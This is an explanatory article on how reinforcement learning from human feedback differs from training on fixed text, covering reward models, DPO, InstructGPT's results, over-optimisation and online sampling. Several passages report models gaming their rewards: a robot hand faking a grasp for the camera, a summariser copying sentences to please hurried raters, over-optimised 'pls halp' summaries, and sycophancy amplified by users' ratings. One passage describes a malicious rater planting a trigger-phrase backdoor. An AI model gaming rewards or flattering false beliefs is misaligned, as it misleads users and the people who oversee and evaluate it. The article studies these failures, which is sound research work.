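# Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Training on Fixed Data: What Interaction Adds and How Raters and Users Can Misdirect a Model

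## What a fixed corpus teaches and what human ratings teach

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text before it. It writes by picking one token after another. Developers have two broad ways of shaping what it writes. In fixed-data training, they adjust the model until it predicts existing text well, such as web pages or written example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model produces its own answers, people judge them, and developers make the kind of answer people preferred more likely. Most well-known chatbots have had both kinds of training. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat among the models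 for which RLHF was a key part of training.

If developers can train a model on good text, why do they also pay people to judge its answers? And what can go wrong when those people are mistaken, hurried, unrepresentative or hostile?

One reason to collect human ratings is that a model trained to imitate a corpus learns how often people say things as well as what they say. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A useful model should know about the misconception but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject. A developer who wants better but rarer answers needs a signal beyond the corpus to identify them.

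### Who writes, who judges, and when

Developers usually train a chatbot in stages, which differ in where the text comes from and in who passes judgement on it.

| Stage | Who writes the text | Who judges it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Authors of web pages and other documents, for their own purposes | Nobody rates single passages; developers filter the collection | Before training |
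| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Hired writers or existing models | Whoever decides that an answer is worth imitating | Before training |
| Offline preference training | Usually an earlier version of the model | Raters, who pick the better of two answers | Before training, into a stored file |
| RLHF with a reward model | The model in training | Raters judge a sample; a second model, trained on their choices, scores the rest | Raters in rounds, the second model throughout |
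| Training on live user feedback | The released product | Its users | After release, for the next update |

Pretraining is the largest stage. The probability that a model gives to a whole text is a product with one factor per token:

P(text) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

Training raises the logarithm of this product over a huge corpus, which produces a model that continues documents. Nathan Lambert's *RLHF Book* (2026) gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base supplies George W. Bush's name and then continues with the governor of Florida, a list of dated events and something like a search result. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages of training, answers in two sentences and stops.

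SFT uses the same formula on different text. The model now predicts example answers to example requests, and so learns to answer requests. Lambert estimates that the early recipe, from OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), used around ten thousand examples, mainly from human writers, while the later Tülu 3 recipe used about a million, mainly from other models.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) identifies several problems with training a model to predict examples, even good ones. The likelihood objective penalises an invented fact no more than a harmless choice between synonyms. It also rewards the model for putting probability on every example in the set, including poor ones. And a model that has only learned to continue other people's sentences can make mistakes when it has to continue its own.

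Asking people to compare outputs avoids the need for examples, which matters for tasks that people can judge but not perform. Christiano, Leike and colleagues established the modern version of the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), using simulated robots and video games. They taught a one-legged robot to do backflips in under an hour, from 900 comparisons of short clips of its movements. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the idea to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019).

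### From comparisons to probabilities

A rater, meaning a person recruited to judge answers and usually paid for it, sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers prefer this to marks out of ten because, as Ziegler and colleagues found, people struggle to give consistent numbers. To turn the picks into numbers anyway, they use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. Each answer has a reward r, and

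P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins about 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins about 88%. Only the difference in reward matters, so adding the same amount to every answer's reward doesn't change these percentages.

The reward model is a network that estimates r for any answer. Developers usually start from a copy of the SFT model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the network until the formula gives high probability to the choices the raters made. The reward model then scores answers in place of the raters, so a few tens of thousands of comparisons can guide millions of training steps.

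Now the model in training, which the literature calls the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever scores well. Left unchecked this would soon produce text unlike anything the reward model had been trained on, where its scores mean little. Developers therefore charge for distance from a reference model, normally the SFT model. The policy has to maximise

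average reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(policy probability / reference probability) over the answers the policy writes. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. The number β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized relative to reward, so a smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference to increase reward.

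This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues trace to earlier work. For each answer y,

new probability of y = reference probability of y × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Real training runs only approximate it, but it shows the direction and strength of the push.

Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the model has only three possible answers. Answer A is "Sydney", B is "Canberra", and C is "Canberra" with a remark that many people guess Sydney. The raters like C best and A least.

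| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | New probability, β = 1 | New probability, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Sydney | 0.6 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| B: Canberra | 0.3 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| C: Canberra, with remark | 0.1 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

For β = 1, the unscaled weights are 0.6 × 1 = 0.60, 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82 and 0.1 × 7.39 = 0.74. Dividing each by their sum, 2.15, gives the column in the table. Average reward rises from 0.5 to 1.06, or to 1.59 when β is 0.5. Putting all the probability on C would raise the average reward to 2, but the KL term would be log 10, about 2.3. At β = 1 the net score would then be −0.3, compared with 0.77 for the solution shown.

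In SFT on the same prompt, a writer supplies C as the example answer, and training raises C's probability by minimising −log P(C). This loss depends only on P(C), so a model with probabilities 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 for A, B and C scores the same as one with 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, even though the first gives A, the wrong city, four times as often. Ratings provide information about which alternatives are bad, which the written answer does not, and they apply to the whole response, whereas SFT works token by token.

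Written answers can teach a model to give answers it would almost never produce on its own. Ratings are poorly suited to this because the reweighting in the formula only multiplies probabilities that already exist. If an answer has a reference probability of one in a million and a reward of 2, then at β = 1 its probability rises to at most about seven in a million, provided no other reward is negative. In practice, no rater would ever see that answer to reward it. If the model cannot yet produce a good answer, somebody has to write one, which is a large part of why developers run SFT before asking for ratings.

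The summarisation experiments of Stiennon and colleagues show how much the extra signal can add. They trained some models to imitate the summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, trained others by RLHF, and had people compare the models' summaries with the users' own. The labellers preferred the output of an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters to the users' summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation-trained model ten times its size. Length accounts for some of this, because the RLHF models wrote longer summaries. Controlling for length cut their preference rate by about 5%, and at the 6.7-billion size it explained about a third of the gap between the two methods. The researchers had also instructed the labellers at length, so the result is a fair test of whether the method produces what the raters like, but a weaker test of whether everyone would like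 it. The labellers did agree with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other.

### Training on stored comparisons and on users

RLHF needs several models and a good deal of engineering. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does away with most of it. They turned the solution above around, so that the reward appears in terms of the policy:

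r(y) = β × log(new probability of y / reference probability of y) + β × log Z

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the Z terms cancel, leaving a formula for the raters' choices that contains only the policy and the reference. In the Canberra example with β = 1, log(0.34/0.1) − log(0.38/0.3) is 1 up to rounding, which is the reward gap between C and B. Developers can therefore train the policy directly on a file of comparisons. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the step is larger where the policy ranks the pair incorrectly.

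DPO in this form never samples a new answer. The ratings cover only text that an earlier model wrote, so if the policy develops a new fault during training, no rating addresses it. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that fresh sampling in principle adds no information about what raters want, yet methods that sample do better in practice.

At the other extreme, a company can keep collecting judgements after release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT: it takes a pretrained model, applies supervised fine-tuning on ideal responses from people or existing models, then runs reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once. For one update in April 2025, the company added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI thinks these clicks are often useful, since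 a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it also found that they can favour agreeable answers.

Unlike independent raters, users rate the answers to their own questions. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that users' ratings produce more flattering models than independent ratings do, because people who hold a false belief will tend to mark down an answer that corrects it. They have not tested this.

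RLHF differs from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or code passes its tests. Developers use verifiable rewards heavily for reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1. A bad reward in that method means somebody specified the check wrongly, whereas an RLHF reward model may favour bad answers even if it has learned its raters' preferences perfectly.

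### Feedback counts whether or not it is right

The case for training on human ratings is that a rater can read the model's recent output and mark down the particular false claims or evasions that this model is prone to. A fixed corpus contains other people's errors and successes instead. But raters have to keep judging new output as the model changes. When Christiano and colleagues gathered comparisons only at the start of training, one of their agents learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to score, and it repeated the same rally indefinitely.

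The case against rests on the same mechanism, which raises the probability of the answers raters prefer, whether or not they are true. Suppose the raters for the Canberra question believe the capital is Sydney, and the rewards come out as 2, 1 and 0 instead of 0, 1 and 2. The probability of "Sydney" then rises from 0.60 to 0.83 at β = 1, and to 0.93 at β = 0.5. Fixed-data training on a corpus in which the capital was wrong 60% of the time would have left the model wrong about 60% of the time, but optimising for the raters' mistaken preference makes it wrong nearly always.

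A bug in Ziegler and colleagues' code showed how completely a policy follows the sign of its reward. The bug flipped that sign, so training pushed the model towards whatever raters liked least. It also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, which kept the text fluent. The raters had correctly followed instructions to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and found out only when the run had finished.

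Ordinary reward signals are mixed, sometimes favouring truth and sometimes agreement with the user. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the error, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies increased agreement with the false belief on the prompts where reward favoured agreement, and reduced it on the others. Optimisation therefore amplified the reward model's existing bias, whether toward the truth or away from it. They also show mathematically that the effect is small where the starting model almost never gives the agreeing reply, which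 is one way good fixed-data training limits the damage from bad ratings.

### Four kinds of bad feedback

Bad feedback comes in several forms, and a remedy for one may not work for another. The survey by Casper and colleagues covers most of what can go wrong.

Honest, attentive raters give mistaken feedback when they cannot tell that an answer is bad. In the survey's clearest example, raters watched flat video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself between the object and the viewer, which looked like grasping on screen. Casper and colleagues count errors on difficult tasks among the fundamental limits of RLHF, because better management of raters can reduce these errors but not eliminate them.

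Unrepresentative feedback accurately reflects what the raters prefer, but the raters differ from the people the model will serve. The Bradley–Terry model hides this problem. If 73% of choices favour one answer, the reward gap is 1, whether every rater leans mildly towards that answer or 73% always prefer it and 27% always reject it. Swamy and colleagues note that the Bradley–Terry assumptions are unreasonable once developers pool many raters, as they must at scale.

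Careless feedback comes from people who could have judged correctly but did not take the trouble. Many raters earn a fixed sum per item, which encourages them to rush, and some hand the work to a chatbot. Random errors do less harm than shortcuts that many raters share. Christiano and colleagues assumed that one response in ten was random. At that rate, if nobody corrects for the errors, a true reward gap of 2 is estimated as about 1.7, and the answers keep their order. In the summarisation task of Ziegler and colleagues, some raters apparently took a shortcut, checking accuracy by looking for sentences copied from the source. The model became what the researchers called a "smart copier". It copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles, and the raters preferred its summaries of the posts to the human-written ones in 96% of comparisons.

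It is hard to establish how common bad labels are, because careful people also disagree. *RLTHF* (2025), a paper on reducing the cost of human labelling, trained reward models on two public collections of comparisons. The models' rankings differed from 25% of the human labels in HH-RLHF, a set of chatbot dialogues, and 20% in the Reddit summarisation set. Reversing those labels before DPO raised the trained model's win rate against its SFT starting point from 51.0% to 55.7% on the dialogues, and from 59.4% to 60.2% on the summaries. The improvement on dialogues suggests that a fair number of the reversed labels were errors, but not necessarily all of them, because the rankings of a reward model fitted to everyone's choices will also differ from those of a consistent minority.

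In a 2023 survey, Casper and colleagues describe a malicious rater who behaves normally except when a chosen phrase appears in the prompt, and then always prefers the harmful answer. This could train the model to give harmful answers whenever it sees the phrase. Honest raters cannot outvote this person if they never see prompts containing the phrase. Casper and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether the attack was feasible. They added that a similar attack had already worked against fine-tuning on written instructions, with very few examples, and that an attacker could realistically poison web-scale training sets too.

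## InstructGPT: demonstrations and ratings compared on one model

OpenAI researchers produced most of the early evidence that training on ratings improves a language model beyond what imitation achieves. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues studied the method on a single task, summarisation. In 2022, InstructGPT extended it to the tasks OpenAI's customers were requesting, and compared plain, prompted, imitation-trained and RLHF versions of the same model.

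### Summaries of posts and news articles

People often write the text in a corpus for a different purpose from the one a model will serve. Stiennon and colleagues found an example when they tested their summarization models on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The summaries that models usually imitate for these articles are the "highlights" from the news sites. Raters gave the highlights an average of 5.54 out of 7, but gave the first three sentences of each article 6.23. The opening sentences were about 50% longer, but still scored 5.68 after an adjustment for length. The researchers then looked at 20 cases in which raters had strongly preferred the opening sentences. In 13 of them the highlights left out a key point, often because the writer assumed the reader had seen the headline, and in 10 they contained information that was not in the article. A model that imitated the highlights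 perfectly would learn to leave out key points and add information missing from the article.

The researchers also used the news articles to test whether training on one kind of text carries over to another. An RLHF model with 6.7 billion parameters, trained only on Reddit posts, scored 5.25 on the articles. A model of the same size trained to imitate Reddit users' summaries scored 4.41, and one trained to imitate the news highlights themselves scored 5.40. So training on ratings improved summarising in general, and nearly made up for the lack of news examples. Length again contributed, since the RLHF summaries were about 50 characters longer than those of the Reddit imitator. By the researchers' own estimates of the effect of length, this would explain between a fifth and a half of the difference between those two models.

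The study doesn't show that ratings were the best use of the raters' time. Collecting about 65,000 comparisons took thousands of hours. For a fair test, the researchers would have had to pay people to spend as many hours writing good summaries, then train a model to imitate them. They judged this too expensive, so the imitation-trained models learned from existing summaries by Reddit users.

### How far to push the policy

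A reward model only estimates what raters would say. To test how far a policy can be optimized against that estimate, Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against one reward model, each with a different KL penalty β, and had raters compare the resulting summaries with the Reddit users' own. Lowering β from 0.10 to 0.07 and then 0.05 raised the KL divergence from the starting model, which went from 3.8 to 9.4 and then 19.0. With light optimization, raters liked the summaries more. With stronger optimization, the reward model predicted further improvement while the raters' approval fell, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries.

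The researchers published samples from a policy with a KL divergence of 250. For a post about a fridge that had been broken for a month, the policy produced "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Most of the other samples follow the same template, and many end with "pls halp". The samples still convey roughly what each post was about.

Some of this probably comes from quirks of the reward models. About two-thirds of the training posts concerned relationships, where people usually want advice, so a good summary often ended with a request for it. When the researchers added "What should I do?" to summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice, the final 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the altered summary higher about two-thirds of the time. The reward models also undervalued brevity.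 When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, human evaluators preferred the edited version about 76% of the time, but the reward models scored it higher less than two-thirds of the time. These errors matter little when a reward model compares two ordinary summaries, but much more when thousands of training steps reward the policy for exploiting them.

This is over-optimisation, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as the regime in which raising the measured reward lowers the true one. Measuring it precisely would take a huge number of human judgements. Gao and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), therefore let a "gold-standard" reward model play the part of the raters. It supplied the labels for training a second reward model, and the researchers could then check how policies trained against the second model fared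 with the first. For reinforcement learning, the gain in true score followed a simple curve:

gain = d × (a − b × log d), where d = √KL(policy, reference)

The constants a and b depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data used to train it. The gain peaks at log d = a/b − 1, where its slope is zero, and falls back to zero at log d = a/b. Whatever the constants, a policy has lost everything it gained once it reaches about 2.7 times the best distance d, or about 7.4 times the best KL divergence. Developers can't locate the peak from the score used in training, so they need fresh human judgements, or some other independent check, to know when to stop.

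Training without a reward model does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality, and found that the same curve fit the results. Correcting for answer length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

Stiennon and colleagues compared reward models with ROUGE, an automatic measure of how much a summary's wording overlaps with a human-written one. They had a model write up to 2,048 summaries of each post and kept the one that scored highest on either ROUGE or a reward model. As the number of summaries grew, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level when they selected by ROUGE than when they selected by a reward model. The reward models were flawed targets, but they were better than similarity to a reference summary.

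### Four versions of GPT-3

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text. They tested the models in four forms: unchanged, with a prompt, after SFT and after RLHF. They called the RLHF version InstructGPT. The prompt was a passage placed before the user's request to get GPT-3 to follow instructions. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour competing to write the best one.

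About 40 contractors, whom the researchers had chosen with a screening test, supplied the human data. There were three sets:

| Data set | Training prompts | Written by contractors | From customers | What the contractors added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 model answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

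The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3 on the written answers, or demonstrations. They then trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on the rankings. Finally, they ran reinforcement learning on customers' prompts, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO) with a KL penalty of β = 0.02. Ranking collects comparisons efficiently, because four ranked answers contain 6 pairs and nine contain 36. Most of the ranked answers came from SFT models, and some came from earlier RLHF policies.

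The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and usually only one of them judged each comparison. If every pair has a better answer and each contractor picks it independently with the same probability, that agreement rate implies a probability of about 84%. Even a model that was better on every prompt would then have a win rate of only about 84%. This is a rough guide rather than a limit, because real pairs vary in difficulty and a very bad answer is easy to spot.

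While collecting training data, the researchers told contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. They reversed this order for the final evaluations because they cared more about truthfulness and harmlessness. InstructGPT was therefore evaluated by somewhat different criteria from those used to train it.

### Which version the raters preferred

At 175 billion parameters, Ouyang and colleagues report these results for InstructGPT on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training:

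| InstructGPT compared with | InstructGPT preferred |
|---|---|
| Plain GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 after SFT on demonstrations | 73% |
| GPT-3 after SFT on FLAN | 78% |
| GPT-3 after SFT on T0 | 79% |

Raters even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. The extra training for the largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for pretraining. A petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second sustained for a day.

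FLAN and T0 are collections of public language-processing tasks, rewritten as instructions. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each, and both versions did worse than a version trained on fewer than 13,000 demonstrations. The public tasks were mostly ones a program can grade, such as classification and question answering. Those made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while about 57% were for open-ended writing or brainstorming. This comparison involves no reinforcement learning, and it is good evidence that choosing the right text can matter far more than having a lot of it.

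A separate group of contractors, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had, so the model had not just learned the tastes of the contractors who trained it. The researchers also split the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the fifth group's preferences with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups used in training. All the contractors came from the same hiring agencies, however, so these results are only weak evidence of how a wider public would judge the answers.

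The RLHF model's 73% win rate over the SFT model probably reflects differences in the amount and source of the data, as well as any advantage of ratings over demonstrations. The RLHF model had human data on about 33,000 more prompts, so it would probably have done better even if both methods were equally effective per hour of human work. Contractors wrote 89% of the prompts used for SFT, often several from a single template, whereas customers supplied 80% of those for the reward model and all of those for reinforcement learning. Customers also supplied the test prompts, so the RLHF model had trained much more on the kind of request it was tested on.

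The training runs also differed in smaller ways. The SFT model made 16 passes over the demonstrations, while the starting point for RLHF made two, with some pretraining text mixed in. The researchers used the reward model's scores to pick the best version of the SFT model, so it benefited from the ratings too. The comparison shows that adding a round of ratings and reinforcement learning to this SFT recipe produced a much better model. Separating the effect of the method from that of the data takes controlled tests, which other researchers ran later.

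### Truthfulness, toxicity and benchmark scores

Automatic tests of the same models don't depend on the contractors' taste. The table gives results for the 175-billion-parameter versions. The last column is InstructGPT, whose training included extra pretraining text for reasons explained below.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 25% | 27% | 75% | 69% |
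| Toxicity, no instruction | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Toxicity, instruction to be respectful | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Toxicity, instruction to be offensive | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reading with arithmetic | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

TruthfulQA consists of 817 questions on which people commonly believe something false, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. SFT roughly doubled the share of true answers, from 28% to 52%, but many of the true ones were uninformative. RLHF greatly increased the share of answers that were both true and informative, though the size of the gain depended on the prompt. When the researchers told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain, this share was 26% for the SFT model and 49%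 for InstructGPT. In another test, on tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%.

The toxicity scores show that InstructGPT had become better at following instructions, good or bad. It was less toxic than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, about as toxic when told nothing, and considerably more toxic when told to be offensive. This is roughly what one would expect, since the contractors had put helpfulness first during training.

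Instructions to raters can also have unwanted effects. Someone asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, and it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT hedges like this partly because their guidelines told contractors to reward epistemic humility. The contractors may have rewarded hedging in general, and training with the reward model would then have taught InstructGPT to hedge.

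The last three rows show the losses from RLHF. When trained without extra pretraining text, the largest model lost 18 points on SQuADv2 and 13 on translation. The researchers call this an "alignment tax", meaning a loss of ability that comes with training a model to behave as people want. SFT also caused some losses, including 5 points on translation.

Their remedy was to go on training the model to predict pretraining text during reinforcement learning. They added a third term to the objective:

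average reward − β × KL(policy, reference) + γ × average log-probability of pretraining text

With γ at 27.8 and eight pretraining examples for every answer the policy wrote, the model recovered all of its lost performance on SQuADv2 and most of it on DROP and translation when the prompt included a few worked examples. Without those examples, its DROP score barely recovered, at 15.2 compared with GPT-3's 27.5. Raters liked the model's answers about as much as before.

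The researchers also tried a simpler way to preserve what the model already knew, a stronger KL penalty. On the smallest model, they raised β to 2.0, a hundred times its usual value, but the losses remained and the reward fell sharply. This is probably because the penalty compares the two models only on answers to customers' prompts, so it does little to protect skills that those prompts rarely use. The corpus covers a far wider range of text. InstructGPT, the best-known early success of RLHF, therefore depended on fixed-data training throughout.

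### Loss of variety

A win rate compares one answer with another, so it can't show whether a model would give a thousand users nearly the same story. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) says that RLHF models characteristically have low entropy, meaning they concentrate probability on a few outputs. It adds that they may lose calibration, the match between the probability a model gives an answer and how often that answer is right.

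The formula for the ideal policy in the previous section explains why this can happen. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model, and raters are nearly indifferent between them, preferring the first 52.5% of the time. That corresponds to a reward gap of 0.1. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the ideal policy makes the first answer e^(0.1/0.02), or about 148, times as likely as the second. A model trained to imitate writers who used the two answers equally often would keep using both. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues take a strong position in the title of a 2026 paper, cited in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), where they call KL-regularised reinforcement learning "designed to mode collapse", meaning to settle on a few kinds of output.

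In a test for gender bias by Ouyang and colleagues, imitating demonstrations narrowed a model's choices more than RLHF did. They gave models pairs of sentences that differed only in a pronoun and measured how evenly each model divided its probability between the two. An even split scores 1 bit and complete certainty scores 0. At 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 scored 0.74, the SFT model 0.50, the RLHF model 0.62 and InstructGPT, which added pretraining text to RLHF, 0.74. The SFT model scored lowest perhaps because it was trained for 16 passes over a small set of demonstrations, and adding pretraining text brought the spread back to GPT-3's level. These results show that how much variety a model loses depends on the training recipe as well as on whether people rate the answers. They do not show that InstructGPT's writing was as varied as GPT-3's, since choosing between two pronouns is very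 different from choosing a plot for a story.

### Differences from current training

OpenAI's 2025 account of how it trains ChatGPT describes roughly the same order of stages as InstructGPT, but the training data and rewards have changed. Contractors wrote all of InstructGPT's demonstrations, and a single reward model trained on their rankings scored its answers. ChatGPT's training also uses answers from existing models and several reward signals, and the training of reasoning models adds verifiable rewards.

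Imitation training has changed even more. Tülu 3's SFT set is about eighty times the size of InstructGPT's. The models that wrote most of it may have learned from ratings, and if so, a model that imitates their answers also learns some of what the raters taught. The 73% win rate from 2022 therefore measures how much ratings improved a model trained on a small set of mainly contractor-written prompts and answers, and is a poor guide to how much they would improve a modern SFT model.

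## Why sampling from the model helps when the ratings are the same

The comparison of InstructGPT with its SFT version did not separate the effect of the method from the effect of extra human data. A cleaner test would train two models on the same human comparisons, one with DPO and the other with RLHF. No person judges the answers the RLHF model writes during training, so it is hard to see what it could learn about people's preferences that the DPO model could not.

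Swamy and colleagues sharpen this puzzle with the data processing inequality, a principle from information theory that processing data can lose information about its source but cannot add any. A reward model is a processed form of the comparisons, and the new answers come from the policy itself, so neither should add information about what raters prefer. The usual argument for letting a learner practise is that it can learn to recover from its own mistakes, as a robot can. That argument doesn't obviously apply here, because an ordinary language model can't delete a word once it has written it.

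### When both methods give the same model

Any policy can double as a reward model, because one can score an answer by the logarithm of the probability the policy gives it. Offline preference training searches among scores of this kind for those that best predict the raters' choices. RLHF searches among separate reward models, and then looks for the policy that suits the winner. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two procedures have the same solutions under three conditions:

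- The reward models and the policies can express exactly the same set of scores.
- Training finds the exact optimum at every stage.
- The policy maximises reward plus entropy (a bonus for spreading probability over many answers), and there is no reference model.

Both methods fit the same formula to the same data over the same set of possible scores, so they learn the same scores. The policy that maximises reward plus entropy then gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(score). Since the score is the logarithm of a probability, exp(score) is that probability, and the result is the policy that offline training already found.

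A second theorem adds the reference model back and shows that RLHF and DPO give the same result, provided the network can represent the best policies. Neither theorem depends on how many comparisons there are or which answers they cover. The condition that the sets of scores are equal is also fairly close to practice, since developers usually build the reward model from a copy of the SFT model.

In an earlier version of the paper, Swamy and colleagues prove a similar result about written examples. A method called SPIN trains a model to prefer human-written answers to answers it has just produced. In one simple variant, the average update is the same as in SFT. The terms from the model's own answers average out to zero because its probabilities always add up to 1. So in that variant, sampling without judging the samples doesn't change the average update.

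### The experiment

Swamy and colleagues tested whether the equivalence holds in practice, using human preferences from the Reddit summarisation data of Stiennon and colleagues. The models were from Pythia, a family of openly available language models, and had 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. The researchers first trained each model with SFT on about 117,000 posts with summaries, then on about 93,000 comparisons, either offline or online.

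The offline version was ordinary DPO. For the online version, the researchers trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same SFT model. Then they had the policy write 25 summaries of each post, ranked them with the reward model, and used the top and bottom summaries as a new comparison. Both versions used the DPO loss, the same settings and the same number of training steps, so only the training pairs differed. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each model's summaries with human-written ones on 600 posts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won, averaged over three training runs.

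| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| SFT, then offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| SFT, then two passes of offline DPO | 52.2 | – |
| SFT, then online DPO | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| SFT, then offline DPO, then online DPO | 59.3 | 59.4 |

For the same number of steps, online training gave a win rate about 6 points higher at both model sizes. A win rate measured on 600 posts has a standard error of about 2 points, so the drop from 60.8 to 59.4 in the last column means little, but chance is unlikely to explain a 6-point gap that appears twice. Extra training doesn't explain the gap either, since a second offline pass added 2.5 points to the smaller model, while an online round in its place added 9.6.

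Another language model judged these comparisons, and online training might have exploited its quirks. Swamy and colleagues therefore also calculated each policy's score on the training objective, which combines predicting the raters' choices with staying close to the reference model. Adding a round of online training after offline DPO improved this score too. The stored ratings seem to have contained useful information that offline training did not extract.

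### Rival explanations

Some researchers have concluded that feedback on a model's own answers is more valuable, but Swamy and colleagues object that this doesn't explain why. A reward model trained on the old answers labels the new ones, and in principle one could calculate the best policy from that reward model without sampling anything.

In 2024, Song and colleagues gave a more specific explanation based on coverage, meaning which possible answers appear in the stored comparisons. The KL penalty is an average over answers the policy generates. A method that never samples can therefore control the policy's distance from the reference model only if the stored data cover everything the policy might generate.

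The Australian capital question shows the problem. Suppose the stored comparisons only ever set "Sydney" against "Canberra", and imply a reward gap of 1 in Canberra's favour. The reference model gives these answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and gives the remaining 0.1 to "Melbourne", which no rater saw. At β = 1, the DPO loss is lowest when Canberra is about 1.36 times as likely as Sydney. Two very different policies satisfy this:

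| Answer | Reference | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.042 |
| Canberra | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.058 |
| Melbourne | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| KL divergence from reference | 0 | 0.1 | 1.8 |

The DPO loss is the same for both policies, even though the second nearly always answers "Melbourne". With online training, the second policy would produce "Melbourne" constantly, the reward model would score it, and the KL penalty would be large.

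Swamy and colleagues accept that coverage contributes to the gap but doubt that it explains all of it. Adding a KL penalty to DPO narrows the gap without closing it, and some methods do well with no reference model. Online methods also win on tasks where staying close to the reference model hardly matters. Their last argument is that both arms of their experiment used the same form of regularisation. This is weaker, because the coverage argument is about which answers the regularisation acts on, and the two arms trained on different answers.

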